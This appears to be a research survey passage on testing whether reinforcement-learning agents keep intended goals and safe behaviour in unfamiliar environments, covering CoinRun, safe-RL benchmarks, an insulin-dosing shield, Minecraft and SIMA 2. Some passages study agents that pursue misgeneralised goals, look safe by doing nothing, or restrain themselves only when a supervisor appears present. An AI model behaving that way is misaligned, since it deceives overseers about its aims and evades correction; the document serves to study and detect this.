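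A designer cannot fairly expect an agent to guess which of two goals was intended if nothing in its training separated them. It is more reasonable to expect the agent to pursue both goals where that is harmless, or to ask which one was meant. A robot that acts on the wrong goal still fails a safety test, whoever is to blame for the ambiguity. Evaluators should write down the intended goal before the test, so that they cannot choose an interpretation to suit the result.

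### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Placing some coins at random works if the designer already knows which goals to separate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a method that searches for suitable levels automatically. An adversary program looks for levels with high *regret*, and the agent trains on those. Regret is the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets there.

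Suppose cheese is worth one point and is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training levels. An agent that always runs to the corner loses the point in those levels, so its average return is only 0.01 below the best possible. Ordinary training might stop improving the agent then. But the agent's regret in the unusual levels is 1, and an adversary that finds them can keep presenting them until the agent learns to follow the cheese.

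*Minimax regret* means making the worst regret as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy comes within ε of this minimum, its average return is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of levels in the defined space. Ordinary training has no such guarantee. If distinguishing levels make up a share of at most ε, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still be within ε of the best average return in training. (The proofs assume that the policy has full information about the level.)

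The researchers tested this in three simple maze games. To avoid goal misgeneralisation, ordinary training on random levels needed about 10 per cent distinguishing levels in two games and about 1 per cent in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method they tried succeeded with 1 per cent distinguishing levels. The most advanced version, which edits levels to create similar ones and calculates the best possible return exactly, was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

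The best possible return can rarely be calculated exactly outside simple games. When the same method estimated it from the highest return achieved so far, the method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. High returns in that game's distinguishing levels were hard to reach by chance, so the estimates misled the adversary.

The method also assumes that the adversary can produce distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. When the original training set had no such levels, the most advanced version succeeded only if its edits could create them. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover situations outside the level space the designers defined, and those situations matter most for open-world generalisation.

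### Asking which goal was meant

Armstrong and colleagues tried to recover the intended goal without any rewards from the new levels. Their agent explored 50 CoinRun levels in which the coin had been moved. ACE, an algorithm for *concept extrapolation*, compared the new images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose between them using an example image for each.

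After 100,000 further training steps with the chosen reward function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. A "prudent" version, which pursued the average of the two candidate reward functions without asking anyone, reached 65.42 per cent. Both did better than the script that only goes right, which collected the coin in 55.50 per cent.

Even the better version missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, although the paper's subtitle is *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*. The researchers report no score for an agent trained on these levels with the true reward, so it is unclear how many of the misses come from a lack of skill. Both versions also learned from the new kind of level beforehand, so the test measures adaptation rather than zero-shot generalisation. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily check how it finds its candidates.

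Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask for help during the test. An expert agent chose the next action whenever the CoinRun agent's uncertainty passed a threshold. Help improved performance on 1,000 levels with moved coins, but agents that asked when unsure of their next action usually asked at the right-hand wall, after missing the coin. Asking at random moments worked better, and about as well as asking when the agent's internal representation of the picture showed unusual patterns.

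To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. The program that received the full picture called the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal representation called 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it, mostly near ledges. The researchers suggest that the agent's network does not represent the coin, in which case the agent could not detect that the coin had moved. jbkjr and Langosco found some sensitivity to coins in the CoinRun network they examined, so this may vary between trained agents.

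## Tests of whether safe behaviour survives a new environment

A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen can bring every plate to the right sink and still break a glass on each trip. To measure such damage, researchers give the agent a second signal alongside the reward. This signal, the cost, counts unsafe events, and the agent has to keep it under a limit.

### Maximising reward under a cost limit

The usual mathematical description of this task is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost function and a limit d to an ordinary MDP. The agent has to

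maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at time step t, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over episodes. Experimenters usually compare the limit with the plain, undiscounted sum of costs in an episode. If each time step in contact with an obstacle costs 1 and the limit is 25, the agent may spend an average of 25 time steps per episode touching obstacles.

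A designer could simply subtract the cost from the reward, but would then have to decide in advance how many points a collision is worth. The Lagrangian method finds this exchange rate during training. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times its cost, and after each round of practice the training program updates λ:

λ ← λ + η × (J_C − d)

Here J_C is the average cost per episode, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.035 and a limit of 25, an average cost of 45 raises λ by 0.7, so collisions are penalised more heavily in the next round. When the average cost is below the limit, λ falls, but never below zero. PPO-Lagrangian combines this rule with PPO.

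An agent can satisfy the constraint and still be dangerous. The limit applies to average cost, so an agent with no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the hundredth still meets a limit of 10. The average also covers only the training environments. Suppose that falling into a pit in the platform game has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1. The cloud agent never falls on its training level, so it meets the limit there, but on the new level it falls every time and its average cost is ten times the limit.

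### The first safety benchmarks

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents eight safety problems on grids of at most ten by ten cells. In each environment, the agent receives a reward but never observes the performance function, which scores what the designers actually want. In one grid, the agent earns its reward by reaching a goal, but a box blocks the way. The performance function subtracts 5 points if the agent pushes the box against a wall and 10 if it pushes the box into a corner, because nobody can then put it back. An agent that does nothing causes no harm but may score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

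In another of the grids, the agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, then is tested on a map where the bridge is one cell higher or lower. Leike and colleagues deliberately trained it on a single map, because practice with many bridge positions would have made the test map just another example of the same kind. An agent could pass by looking for the lava as it walks, or by learning a route that keeps well away from it. The researchers tried two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the benchmark's environments satisfactorily.

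Two larger benchmarks followed in 2019. SafeLife measures side effects in generated puzzle levels that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die. In OpenAI's Safety Gym, simulated robots move among hazards and receive separate reward and cost signals. Later benchmarks have largely kept this format.

### Doom and simulated robots

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built the six tasks in *HASARD* with the engine of the shooting game *Doom*. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and avoids poison. In Precipice Plunge, it must reach the bottom of a cave quickly without long falls. In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at moving targets while neutral figures wander nearby. The agent sees a first-person picture of 160 by 120 pixels. Each task has three difficulty levels and its own cost limit. The researchers trained PPO, which ignores the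 cost, and five methods that account for it, for 500 million time steps with five random seeds.

On the hardest level of Remedy Rush, PPO earned a reward of 53.16 with a cost of 68.27. P3O, which penalises costs more heavily when the agent exceeds the limit, earned 14.29 with a cost of 4.19. The simplest method, which subtracts the cost from the reward, earned 0.01 with a cost of 0.02, evidently because its agents had learned to pick up almost nothing.

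*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) used a faster simulator for eight tasks with physical bodies. A sphere moves between goals among hazards, a humanoid walks under a low ceiling, and a six-legged spider has to walk with some of its feet off the ground. The paper compared PPO with seven safe methods at three difficulty levels, with ten seeds and a cost limit of 25. No method was best throughout. PPO-Lagrangian stayed under the limit in 96 per cent of the 24 combinations of task and level, but earned the highest safe reward in only two. P3O earned the highest safe reward in eight and stayed under the limit in 71 per cent.

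These agents received sensor readings, such as their distance from nearby hazards. When the researchers gave four of the methods 64-by-64-pixel images instead, none learned a meaningful policy in five of the eight tasks. In the other three, the agents earned less reward and had more trouble staying under the limit. The CRAX team concludes that learning safe policies from pixels remains largely unsolved. But plain PPO, which trains without the limit, failed at the same five tasks, so the immediate obstacle in those tasks was learning to control a body from images at all.

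Staying under the limit is also weak evidence of caution when the limit is easy to meet. In the easiest versions of two tasks, including the low-ceiling task, even PPO was under the limit at the end of training.

The main results of HASARD and CRAX do not show how agents behave in unfamiliar environments. HASARD averages the last scores recorded during training, and CRAX runs 128 further episodes of the task on which the agent trained. Many tasks place objects at random, so an agent often faces a new arrangement, as it would with a new Procgen seed, but the hazards look and behave as they did in training. CRAX also moves agents from easier to harder levels, but then trains them further, so this is not a zero-shot test. HASARD lists transfer between scenarios as future work.

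### Insulin doses for unfamiliar patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested safe reinforcement learning methods on cases absent from training. Their agents advise simulated people with diabetes on insulin doses and meals. Each patient's body absorbs and responds to insulin differently, but the agent cannot observe those differences and receives only clinical data, such as glucose readings and recent meals.

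The researchers trained eight safe algorithms for three forms of treatment and three age groups. Each agent trained on one patient in one-day simulations, then advised nine new patients for seven days each without further training. The main measure was time in range, the percentage of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. A separate risk index gives extra weight to dangerously low glucose. The table shows averages for five of the algorithms.

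| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk, training patient | Risk, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80 per cent and a risk index below 5 as examples of safety requirements. Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on the training patient, but none met either on the new patients. Time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for those seven. It rose slightly for the eighth, PCPO, which had kept the training patient in range for little more than a third of the time. Ranking the algorithms by generalisation gap would therefore put PCPO first, even though it was the most dangerous.

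Training on one patient is like training on one game level, so a drop is unsurprising. The experiment provides little evidence about agents trained on hundreds of patients. Some of the new patients may also be harder to treat. And if the scores for the training patient came from one-day simulations, the longer test could explain part of the drop.

### Filtering out unsafe actions

Kwon and colleagues then added a *shield*, a program that checks the agent's advice before the patient receives it. The shield takes the insulin doses the agent considers most likely, pairs each with every possible meal size, and forecasts the patient's glucose. A forecast below 80 or above an upper threshold makes that action less probable:

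new probability ∝ old probability × e^M

where M is negative for risky actions. Suppose the agent gives a risky dose a probability of 80 per cent and a safe one 20 per cent. With M = −3 for the risky dose, its probability falls to about 17 per cent. The shield therefore discourages the dose without ruling it out. If glucose has already fallen below 60, a fixed rule blocks all insulin and gives the patient carbohydrates.

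The forecasting model adapts to each patient by combining several learned patterns of glucose change in the proportions that best fit the patient's recent readings. Kwon and colleagues also prove that an action whose forecast stays at 80 or above will keep the true glucose level at 70 or above with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The proof assumes that, for the new patient, the forecast has at least the same probability of never overestimating glucose by more than 10. They warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

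The shield helped most for type 2 patients who used a pump. Time in range for new patients in this group rose by 14 points to 93 per cent with PPO-Lagrangian, and by nearly 14 points to 95 per cent with CPO. For type 1 patients, the changes ranged from a slight loss to a gain of 8 points. For type 2 patients without a pump, time in range rose by 4 points with PPO-Lagrangian, but their glucose also fluctuated more.

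A simpler shield with fixed rules often made matters worse. It responded to high glucose with a large insulin dose, which made glucose fall too far. The shield then recommended food, and the cycle began again. A safety mechanism needs its own test in the new environment because its interventions can also do harm.

### Fewer crashes on new roads

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, tried to make driving agents respond to danger before a crash. In an ordinary Lagrangian method, λ rises only after collisions have pushed the cost over the limit. Their program also shows each camera picture to CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. One of the sentences is "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The average danger score c̄ enters the update:

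λ ← λ + η₁ × (J_C − d) + η₂ × (c̄ − τ)

where τ is the score above which λ should rise. CLIP's scores also feed directly into the reward and cost during training, with less weight on pictures that CLIP finds ambiguous.

The researchers tested the agents in MetaDrive, a traffic simulator that generates its own roads. The cost limit was 25 per episode, and they counted a cost above 100 as a catastrophe. On the medium map, five agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian had catastrophes in 41 per cent of test episodes, compared with 26 per cent for five agents trained with CLIP. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 5 to 26 percentage points.

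This was the only statistically significant improvement across the test environments. Catastrophes rose from 30 to 35 per cent on MetaDrive's easy map and fell from 33 to 31 per cent on its hard one. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that merging traffic on the medium map gives several moments of visible warning, while on the easy map the camera often shows nothing alarming until impact. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The 100 episodes per method are also not independent, because they come from only five agents on the same 20 roads.

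The new term in the update of λ may not explain the improvement. With the published settings, η₂ is 0.01 and τ is 0.5, so an average danger score of 0.6 adds 0.001 to λ, whereas an average cost only 5 points over the limit adds 0.175. On a simulated racetrack, adding the new term alone lowered the average cost from 40.7 to 40.2. Using CLIP's scores directly in the reward and cost may matter more.

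It is also uncertain how new the test roads were. MetaDrive picks a road by dividing the seed by the number of available roads and taking the remainder. With the default of 100 roads, the test seeds 10,000 to 10,019 gave roads 0 to 19, which were also in the training set. On these roads, both methods had catastrophes in about 40 per cent of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming noticed the error and raised the number of roads to 10,000, but dividing the same seeds by 10,000 also leaves remainders of 0 to 19. If the simulator follows the published formula and training drew on all 10,000 roads, the test roads were still in the training set, although each agent would probably have met few of them during training. Evaluators should compare the generated roads rather than rely on seed numbers.

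### Why an agent that barely moves looks safe

An agent may commit few safety violations only because it has stopped doing its task. Tetteh and Fleming warn about this when discussing their racetrack tests. Agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian had catastrophes in only 2 per cent of episodes on unfamiliar tracks, but they made almost no progress.

The warning also applies to their own method. They describe it as the only one with a substantial return on the new tracks, but their figures contradict this.

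| Agents | Return at end of training | Return on new tracks | Catastrophes on new tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 0.10 | 2% |
| With CLIP | 31.8 | 0.07 | 8% |

The agents trained with CLIP may never have driven well. During training, they earn a bonus of up to 0.1 points per time step when the picture matches a description of good driving, or up to 100 points in a 1,000-step episode. If the training return includes this bonus, an agent could reach 31.8 with hardly any progress along the track.

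The main comparison on MetaDrive reports catastrophes and broken limits but not returns, so the fall from 41 to 26 per cent could reflect better driving, less driving, or both. A safety test needs to report both how much of the task the agent completed and how much harm it did. The share of episodes in which the agent finishes the task within the cost limit combines the two, and an agent that avoids harm by staying parked scores zero on this measure.

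### Checking progress at every step

Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, developed a measure that also counts standing still as a failure. They use series of similar tasks in which an agent must reach a goal without touching an obstacle. In one series, a car's starting point and goal both move a fixed distance to the left with each task.

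A neural network, called the *certificate*, learns to assign a number to every position in each task. The number should be zero or more in safe positions, negative in unsafe ones, and lower after each step towards the goal. Each task should also start at a lower number than the previous task ended on. The network learns from a planner's example routes, some of which reach the goal and some of which hit the obstacle.

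The researchers then run an agent on new tasks and count the steps that break these rules. If a car's successive positions have the values 6, 5, 5.5 and 4, the step from 5 to 5.5 is a violation. If a car stays put, every step is a violation because the value never falls. After a collision, all remaining steps count as violations.

In the car experiments, agents trained on 5 tasks and faced 15 new ones. Across the simulated cars and robot arms, algorithms with fewer violations also solved more new tasks. Most algorithms did badly when there were obstacles, and some runs had violations in more than 90 per cent of steps, but several did much better when the researchers removed the obstacles. The violation count also indicates where a route went wrong, which a success rate does not.

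The link with success exists partly because both measures reward steady progress towards the goal. The certificate is a network trained on the first few tasks, so it may be wrong about new ones. The researchers prove that any example route that satisfies all the rules reaches its goal safely, but the proof does not cover an agent's routes in new tasks. The method also needs good example routes. The experiments represented each position as two to eight numbers instead of a picture.

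Requiring progress at every step can penalise sensible behaviour, such as a robot waiting for a child to cross the corridor or stopping to ask whether it may move a vase. Evaluators therefore need to distinguish an agent that has stopped for a good reason from one that never does anything.

### Caution as a response to unfamiliarity

Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, proposes training agents to recognise unfamiliar or uncertain situations and respond cautiously. His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and now finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or irrelevant, and the robot cannot tell which from its training. It should ask somebody and do nothing risky until it gets an answer.

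One objection is that people cannot supervise large numbers of agents. Plaut replies that agents which ask only when necessary need less supervision than agents under constant watch, and that nobody should deploy an agent in a high-stakes job without at least partial supervision. Another objection is that an agent with bad aims would hide its uncertainty. Plaut accepts this, and says the method is meant for use in training, to leave the agent unsure of its own objective so that it has a reason to ask. It is not meant to catch an agent with bad aims after deployment.

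Plaut reports a newer version of the experiments in which a CoinRun agent could call on an expert after the coin had moved. In this version, the expert, once called, keeps control for the rest of the episode. Two simple rules for when to ask for help worked best: asking when even the agent's most probable action has a low probability, and asking at random moments. More elaborate methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask.

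Asking for help at random moments works because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer and so is more likely to ask eventually. As Plaut points out, this is good enough only because running to the wall does no harm. If the agent had been pursuing a harmful goal, the expert would have arrived too late.

An evaluator can measure caution by recording how often an agent stops or asks in familiar and unfamiliar scenes. The table gives invented results for three agents in 100 scenes of each kind.

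| Agent | Asks, familiar scenes | Finishes alone, familiar scenes | Asks, unfamiliar scenes | Accidents, unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 96 | 0 | 30 |
| Always asks | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Asks selectively | 4 | 92 | 75 | 5 |

The agent that always asks looks best if only accidents are counted, although it does no work without help. The difference between its asking rates in familiar and unfamiliar scenes is zero, so its caution does not depend on unfamiliarity. The selective agent asks far more often in unfamiliar scenes and still does most of its familiar work alone. The test should also include scenes that look new but are harmless, such as a kitchen with different wallpaper. If an agent stopped for every new colour, its owner would soon get annoyed and switch off the safeguard.

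Stopping isn't always the safe choice. A robot arm can usually stop safely, but a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger, and the shield in the diabetes study has to give carbohydrates when glucose is very low. Evaluators have to decide in advance which fallback is safe in each scene and make sure the agent can choose it.

### Leaving the rest of a Minecraft world alone

Other proposals would test safe conduct in *Minecraft*, where players can dig up or place almost any block. In one, an agent has to change a marked area, for example by clearing a building plot next to a village, and leave everything else as it was. Because the world consists of blocks, a program can compare the map before and after and count the changes outside the plot. BASALT, an existing *Minecraft* benchmark, includes a similar task in which the agent has to build a house without harming the village.

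To count the blocks an agent changes, evaluators need to run the same world without it for comparison, because crops grow and monsters blow holes in the ground whether or not the agent is there. Leike and colleagues discuss a problem with this kind of baseline when doing nothing leads to a bad result. For example, if an agent puts out a fire that would have burned the village down, the comparison counts every block it saved as a change. The evaluators must also specify whether the agent may fetch wood from the nearby forest, or they will count a reasonable errand as damage.

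A common objection is that such a test measures capability rather than alignment. An agent that knocks down a neighbour's wall may not have understood the instruction, or may have been too clumsy to follow it. Better training would then improve its score, but we still wouldn't know what the agent is trying to do. A capable agent with bad aims could also leave the village untouched for as long as it expected somebody to check.

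Evaluators can test separately whether the agent is able to spare the wall. First they ask it to clear a plot when there is plenty of stone nearby. If it leaves the wall standing, it can evidently recognise the wall and work around it. They then repeat the task with the wall as the quickest source of stone. If the agent now takes the wall apart, it has shown that it can spare the wall but doesn't when sparing it is inconvenient. Clumsiness is then a poor explanation, although the evaluators should also check that the agent can find stone farther away.

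Tests can vary supervision in the same way. One of Leike and colleagues' grids punishes a forbidden shortcut only when a supervisor is present, which is in half of the episodes. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The hidden score subtracts the punishment whenever the agent takes the shortcut, supervised or not. A *Minecraft* version could compare the damage an agent does with and without an apparent observer, though it would miss an agent that recognised both conditions as a test. The objection is therefore right that an undamaged map does not prove good aims, but comparing the two conditions can show when an agent's restraint breaks down. The damage also matters whatever the agent's aims, because villagers lose just as much when it demolishes a wall through clumsiness.

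### Failures behind a good driving record

On real roads, too, a good average safety record can coexist with failures in unusual scenes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, publishes comparisons of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. A driverless fleet could have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still have several cars drive into a stretch of freeway closed for construction. If they hit nobody, these events would not appear in a count of injury crashes. A test that staged such closures and counted each wrongful entry as a safety violation could detect the problem before anyone was injured.

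## Tests in whole worlds the agent has never seen

A staged road closure changes one part of a world the driving agent already knows. Evaluators can also put an agent in a world where it has never acted, so the scenery, objects, controls and sometimes the goal are all new at once. This makes a failure harder to explain than one that follows a single controlled change, but it makes a success better evidence that the agent's skill doesn't depend on the places where it learned.

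### Twenty survival tasks on generated islands

*Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt at such a test. It is a survival game in which a program generates 3D islands with cliffs, chasms, buildings, fruit and animals. The agent receives small colour images with depth information and controls its head, body and two hands separately, as a person would with a virtual-reality headset.

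All 20 tasks in Avalon share the same reward and rules. The player gains energy when it eats and loses energy when a predator attacks it or it falls too far, and the reward is the change in energy. The tasks differ only in what surrounds the food. In *climb*, the player must climb to reach the food. In *stack*, it must pile up objects to reach a high ledge. The 16 basic tasks contain at most one such obstacle, and the four compositional tasks combine several.

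The researchers generated 50 test worlds for each task, 1,000 in all. Thirty-two volunteers played them for about 215 hours, and at least five of them played each world. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the result of random play and 1 is the average human result. The table gives some scores for agents trained with the IMPALA algorithm on only the basic tasks, for 500 million time steps.

| Task | Score |
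|---|---|
| Eat food that is close by | 0.73 |
| Avoid a predator | 0.58 |
| Climb | 0.33 |
| Hunt | 0.13 |
| Throw | 0.00 |
| Average of the 16 basic tasks | 0.27 |
| Average of the 4 compositional tasks | 0.04 |

The compositional tasks seem to have been too hard for these algorithms whether or not they were new, so the drop from 0.27 to 0.04 may not show a failure to combine familiar skills. These agents had never met the compositional tasks in training, but in shorter runs, agents that had trained on all 20 tasks did no better on the compositional ones. An agent that gets past any single obstacle three times in ten will get past three in a row less than 3 per cent of the time, even if combining them adds no difficulty.

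Agents also needed a training programme in which the worlds became harder as the agents improved. Without it, IMPALA scored no better than random play. A positive score did not always mean the agent had learned the intended skill. Some agents opened doors by grabbing the latch and jumping, whereas a person would lift it by hand.

Avalon's worlds were less unfamiliar to the agents than the word "world" suggests, because they differ mainly in terrain. The generator can vary the colour, size and shape of almost everything, but Albrecht and colleagues left most of this variety switched off in the benchmark, so the trees, animals and food keep their appearance. As with Procgen, the basic test worlds come from the same generators as the training worlds.

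Avalon's score does not count harm separately either, but the simulator can log the state of every object, so evaluators could count attacks and falls themselves.

Imbue, the company behind the benchmark, says on its web page *Avalon* that later experiments confirmed that most reinforcement learning algorithms struggle with the complex tasks, although well-tuned PPO agents do reasonably well on the basic ones. Because of these results, the company moved towards agents that reason more explicitly, and it turned to agents that work in code editors, browsers and other text-based environments. It still considers Avalon useful for basic research but doesn't expect to add much to it.

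### Tasks in words, with people as judges

In Avalon, as in nearly every test so far, a program calculates the reward. BASALT, the *Minecraft* benchmark, has no reward function. It began in 2021 as a competition with four tasks, described in a few sentences of English: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build a pen for animals beside a village, and build a house that suits the village. Developers can train their agents with recordings of people doing the tasks or with people's opinions of the agents' attempts.

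The designers favour this format because its worlds offer many reasonable goals. They object to testing such methods on Atari games or in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which researchers teach simulated bodies to walk, because those environments offer few. In *Pong*, the only sensible goal is to return the ball. A simulated leg that has learned only to stay upright already earns a fair share of the points for hopping forward, because the episode ends when it falls. A training method can therefore do well in these environments even if it teaches the agent very little about what people want.

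In *Minecraft*, a player can farm, mine, fight, explore or build, and none of these is the game's main goal. An agent that knows how to play still has to find out which activity the person wants. This is closer to the situation of a household robot, which could do hundreds of things in a kitchen, most of which people would not want. Having many possible activities also makes it easier to notice when an agent has learned the wrong goal. In CoinRun, running to the wall and fetching the coin looked identical throughout training because the level offered little else to do.

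BASALT relies on human judges because no simple program can tell whether a waterfall is scenic. A judge watches two players attempt the same task and decides which did better. A rating system like those used in chess combines many of these decisions into a score for each agent. In the 2022 competition, the judges rated human players well above the best agents, though those agents predate the current generation of models.

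Human judging is slow and expensive. For example, ten agents form 45 pairs, so comparing each pair ten times on each of four tasks would take 1,800 comparisons, or 300 hours at ten minutes each. An automatic score costs almost nothing to repeat. BASALT's ratings are also relative, so judges have to compare a new agent with the old ones before it has a rating. Judges can disagree, or overlook damage at the edge of the picture.

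A program that counts changed blocks would detect that damage, but it couldn't judge whether a house is good. Using both kinds of judgement works better than using either alone.

BASALT tests whether an agent can work out a loosely worded goal in *Minecraft*. Each attempt can take place in a new landscape, but developers may train their agents on as much *Minecraft* as they like, so BASALT does not test agents in an unseen game.

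### SIMA 2 in games it had never played

Google DeepMind held out entire games when it tested SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in 3D worlds. The agent sees the same screen as a human player and uses a keyboard and mouse (SIMA Team, 2025). The team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's general-purpose model. They trained it on recordings of people following instructions as they played, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program could check. Training covered three research simulators and seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*.

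Even in those games, the tests began from saved positions that were not in the training data. But the maps, menus and objects were familiar, so the team also tested SIMA 2 in two games that it had left out of training. One was *ASKA*, in which the player builds a Viking village. The other was *Minecraft*, where the team used 50 kinds of task from a collection called MineDojo, such as harvesting coal or fighting a zombie. It ran each kind from 15 different starting configurations.

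The evaluation program for *Minecraft* reads the game's internal state, so it can check whether the agent has the coal. Commercial games rarely expose this information. In *ASKA*, the program checked the screen for signs of success, such as text in menus and pop-up messages. For some tasks, the text had to stay visible for several seconds, and for others the agent failed if it kept acting for too long after finishing. These rules filter out some accidental successes. But a program that reads messages can detect only events that the game reports in text, so an agent that wrecked a hut on its way to the woodpile could still pass.

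SIMA 2's success rate was over 10 percentage points higher than that of its predecessor, SIMA 1, in each game. In *ASKA*, SIMA 1 could generally do only the simplest things, such as opening the map. In *Minecraft*, SIMA 1 completed two of the 50 kinds of task, while SIMA 2 completed 26.

The figure of 26 out of 50 counts the kinds of task SIMA 2 completed, so it is not a success rate of 52 per cent. If one success in 15 attempts is enough for a kind of task to count as completed, SIMA 2 could have reached 26 with only 26 successes in 750 attempts, or 3.5 per cent. Its lead over SIMA 1 rules out a rate that low, but a wide range of rates remains possible.

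For comparison, the SIMA Team recruited people who had played video games before, but not *ASKA* or *Minecraft*, and gave them written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics. Only their first attempts counted, because they were no longer beginners after two or three tasks. They succeeded in about 32 per cent of attempts on 25 *ASKA* tasks and about 19 per cent on 16 *Minecraft* tasks.

The team concluded that SIMA 2 was approaching the level of a person playing these games for the first time. The newcomers' own results show that this is a low bar, and the team warns against reading much into the comparison. People more often failed because they ran out of time, whereas the agents failed because they explored badly, so a longer time limit would probably have helped the people more. A test of first attempts also leaves out a person's second hour in a game, which looks very different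 from the first five minutes.

### Demonstrations in *The Gunk* and Genie 3

*ASKA* and *Minecraft* are much like the training games, since players in all of them gather resources, craft tools and fight. The team therefore also tried SIMA 2 in two settings less like those games, but did not measure a success rate in either.

In the game *The Gunk*, the player sucks up slime with a handheld device that has no counterpart in the training games. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions along the way. It worked out from the words ABSORB and HOLD on the screen that it had to keep the mouse button pressed. The agent handled the new tool impressively, but the person giving instructions did part of the planning.

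The other setting was a series of worlds generated by Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model. Genie 3 produces an interactive scene from a text description or an image and updates it as the player moves. The team used it to make photorealistic landscapes and city streets. SIMA 2 had trained only in simulators and games, yet it could walk to particular places of interest in these scenes.

These trials show that the transfer from games to realistic pictures can work, but not how often it works, in which scenes the agent fails, or whether it would do anything harmful along the way. Walking to a landmark also requires little of the generated world. Carrying a glass through a crowded room would depend much more on whether Genie 3 simulates physics correctly.

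The SIMA Team also let SIMA 2 practise in *ASKA*. One Gemini model proposed tasks, and another scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a success. On a fixed list of tasks, the scores rose with each round of training until they passed 50 across the list, and on some tasks they exceeded the scores of human recordings. By then, *ASKA* was no longer unseen, so this is evidence of adaptation, not zero-shot generalisation. Because the judge and the agent were both Gemini models, they could have made the same mistakes, though the team had adjusted the judge's scoring rules to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos.

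### Games without instructions

SIMA 2 always received an instruction, but an agent playing the games in ARC-AGI-3 has to work out for itself what the objects are, what the keys do and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026 as part of a series that measures how efficiently AI systems learn new skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games that the foundation's studio made by hand. Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing on the grid changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter.

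Each game has several levels, beginning with an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also wanted every game to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. In practice, they considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

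The foundation also checked that agents could rarely win by playing at random. Apart from the easy opening levels, random play should beat a level at most once in 10,000 tries.

Only 25 of the games are public, as a demonstration. Another 55 are "semi-private" and are used to test commercial models over the internet. The last 55 are fully private and are used in a competition where entries run offline. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and the designers gave them different mechanics so that practice on the public games would help as little as possible.

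### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions an agent needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. For each level that the agent completes,

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

The ratio inside the brackets cannot exceed 1.15, so that one lucky trick does not dominate the result. If people need 10 actions and the agent needs 20, it scores 25 per cent for the level. If it needs 100, the formula gives 1 per cent. In practice, the evaluators stop an agent at five times the human number of actions, when it could earn at most 4 per cent for the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, however much the agent thinks between them.

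Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An agent that completes the first three levels in as many actions as people take and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. An agent that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent. The formula can therefore rank an efficient agent that gets stuck above a less efficient one that finishes the game.

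The human reference comes from members of the public tested at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve 100 per cent of the games in this sense, which doesn't mean that a typical person can solve all of them. For each level, the reference is the median number of actions among those who completed the level. This excludes people who gave up, so matching the reference is harder than matching an average visitor.

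### From below 1 per cent to 100 per cent

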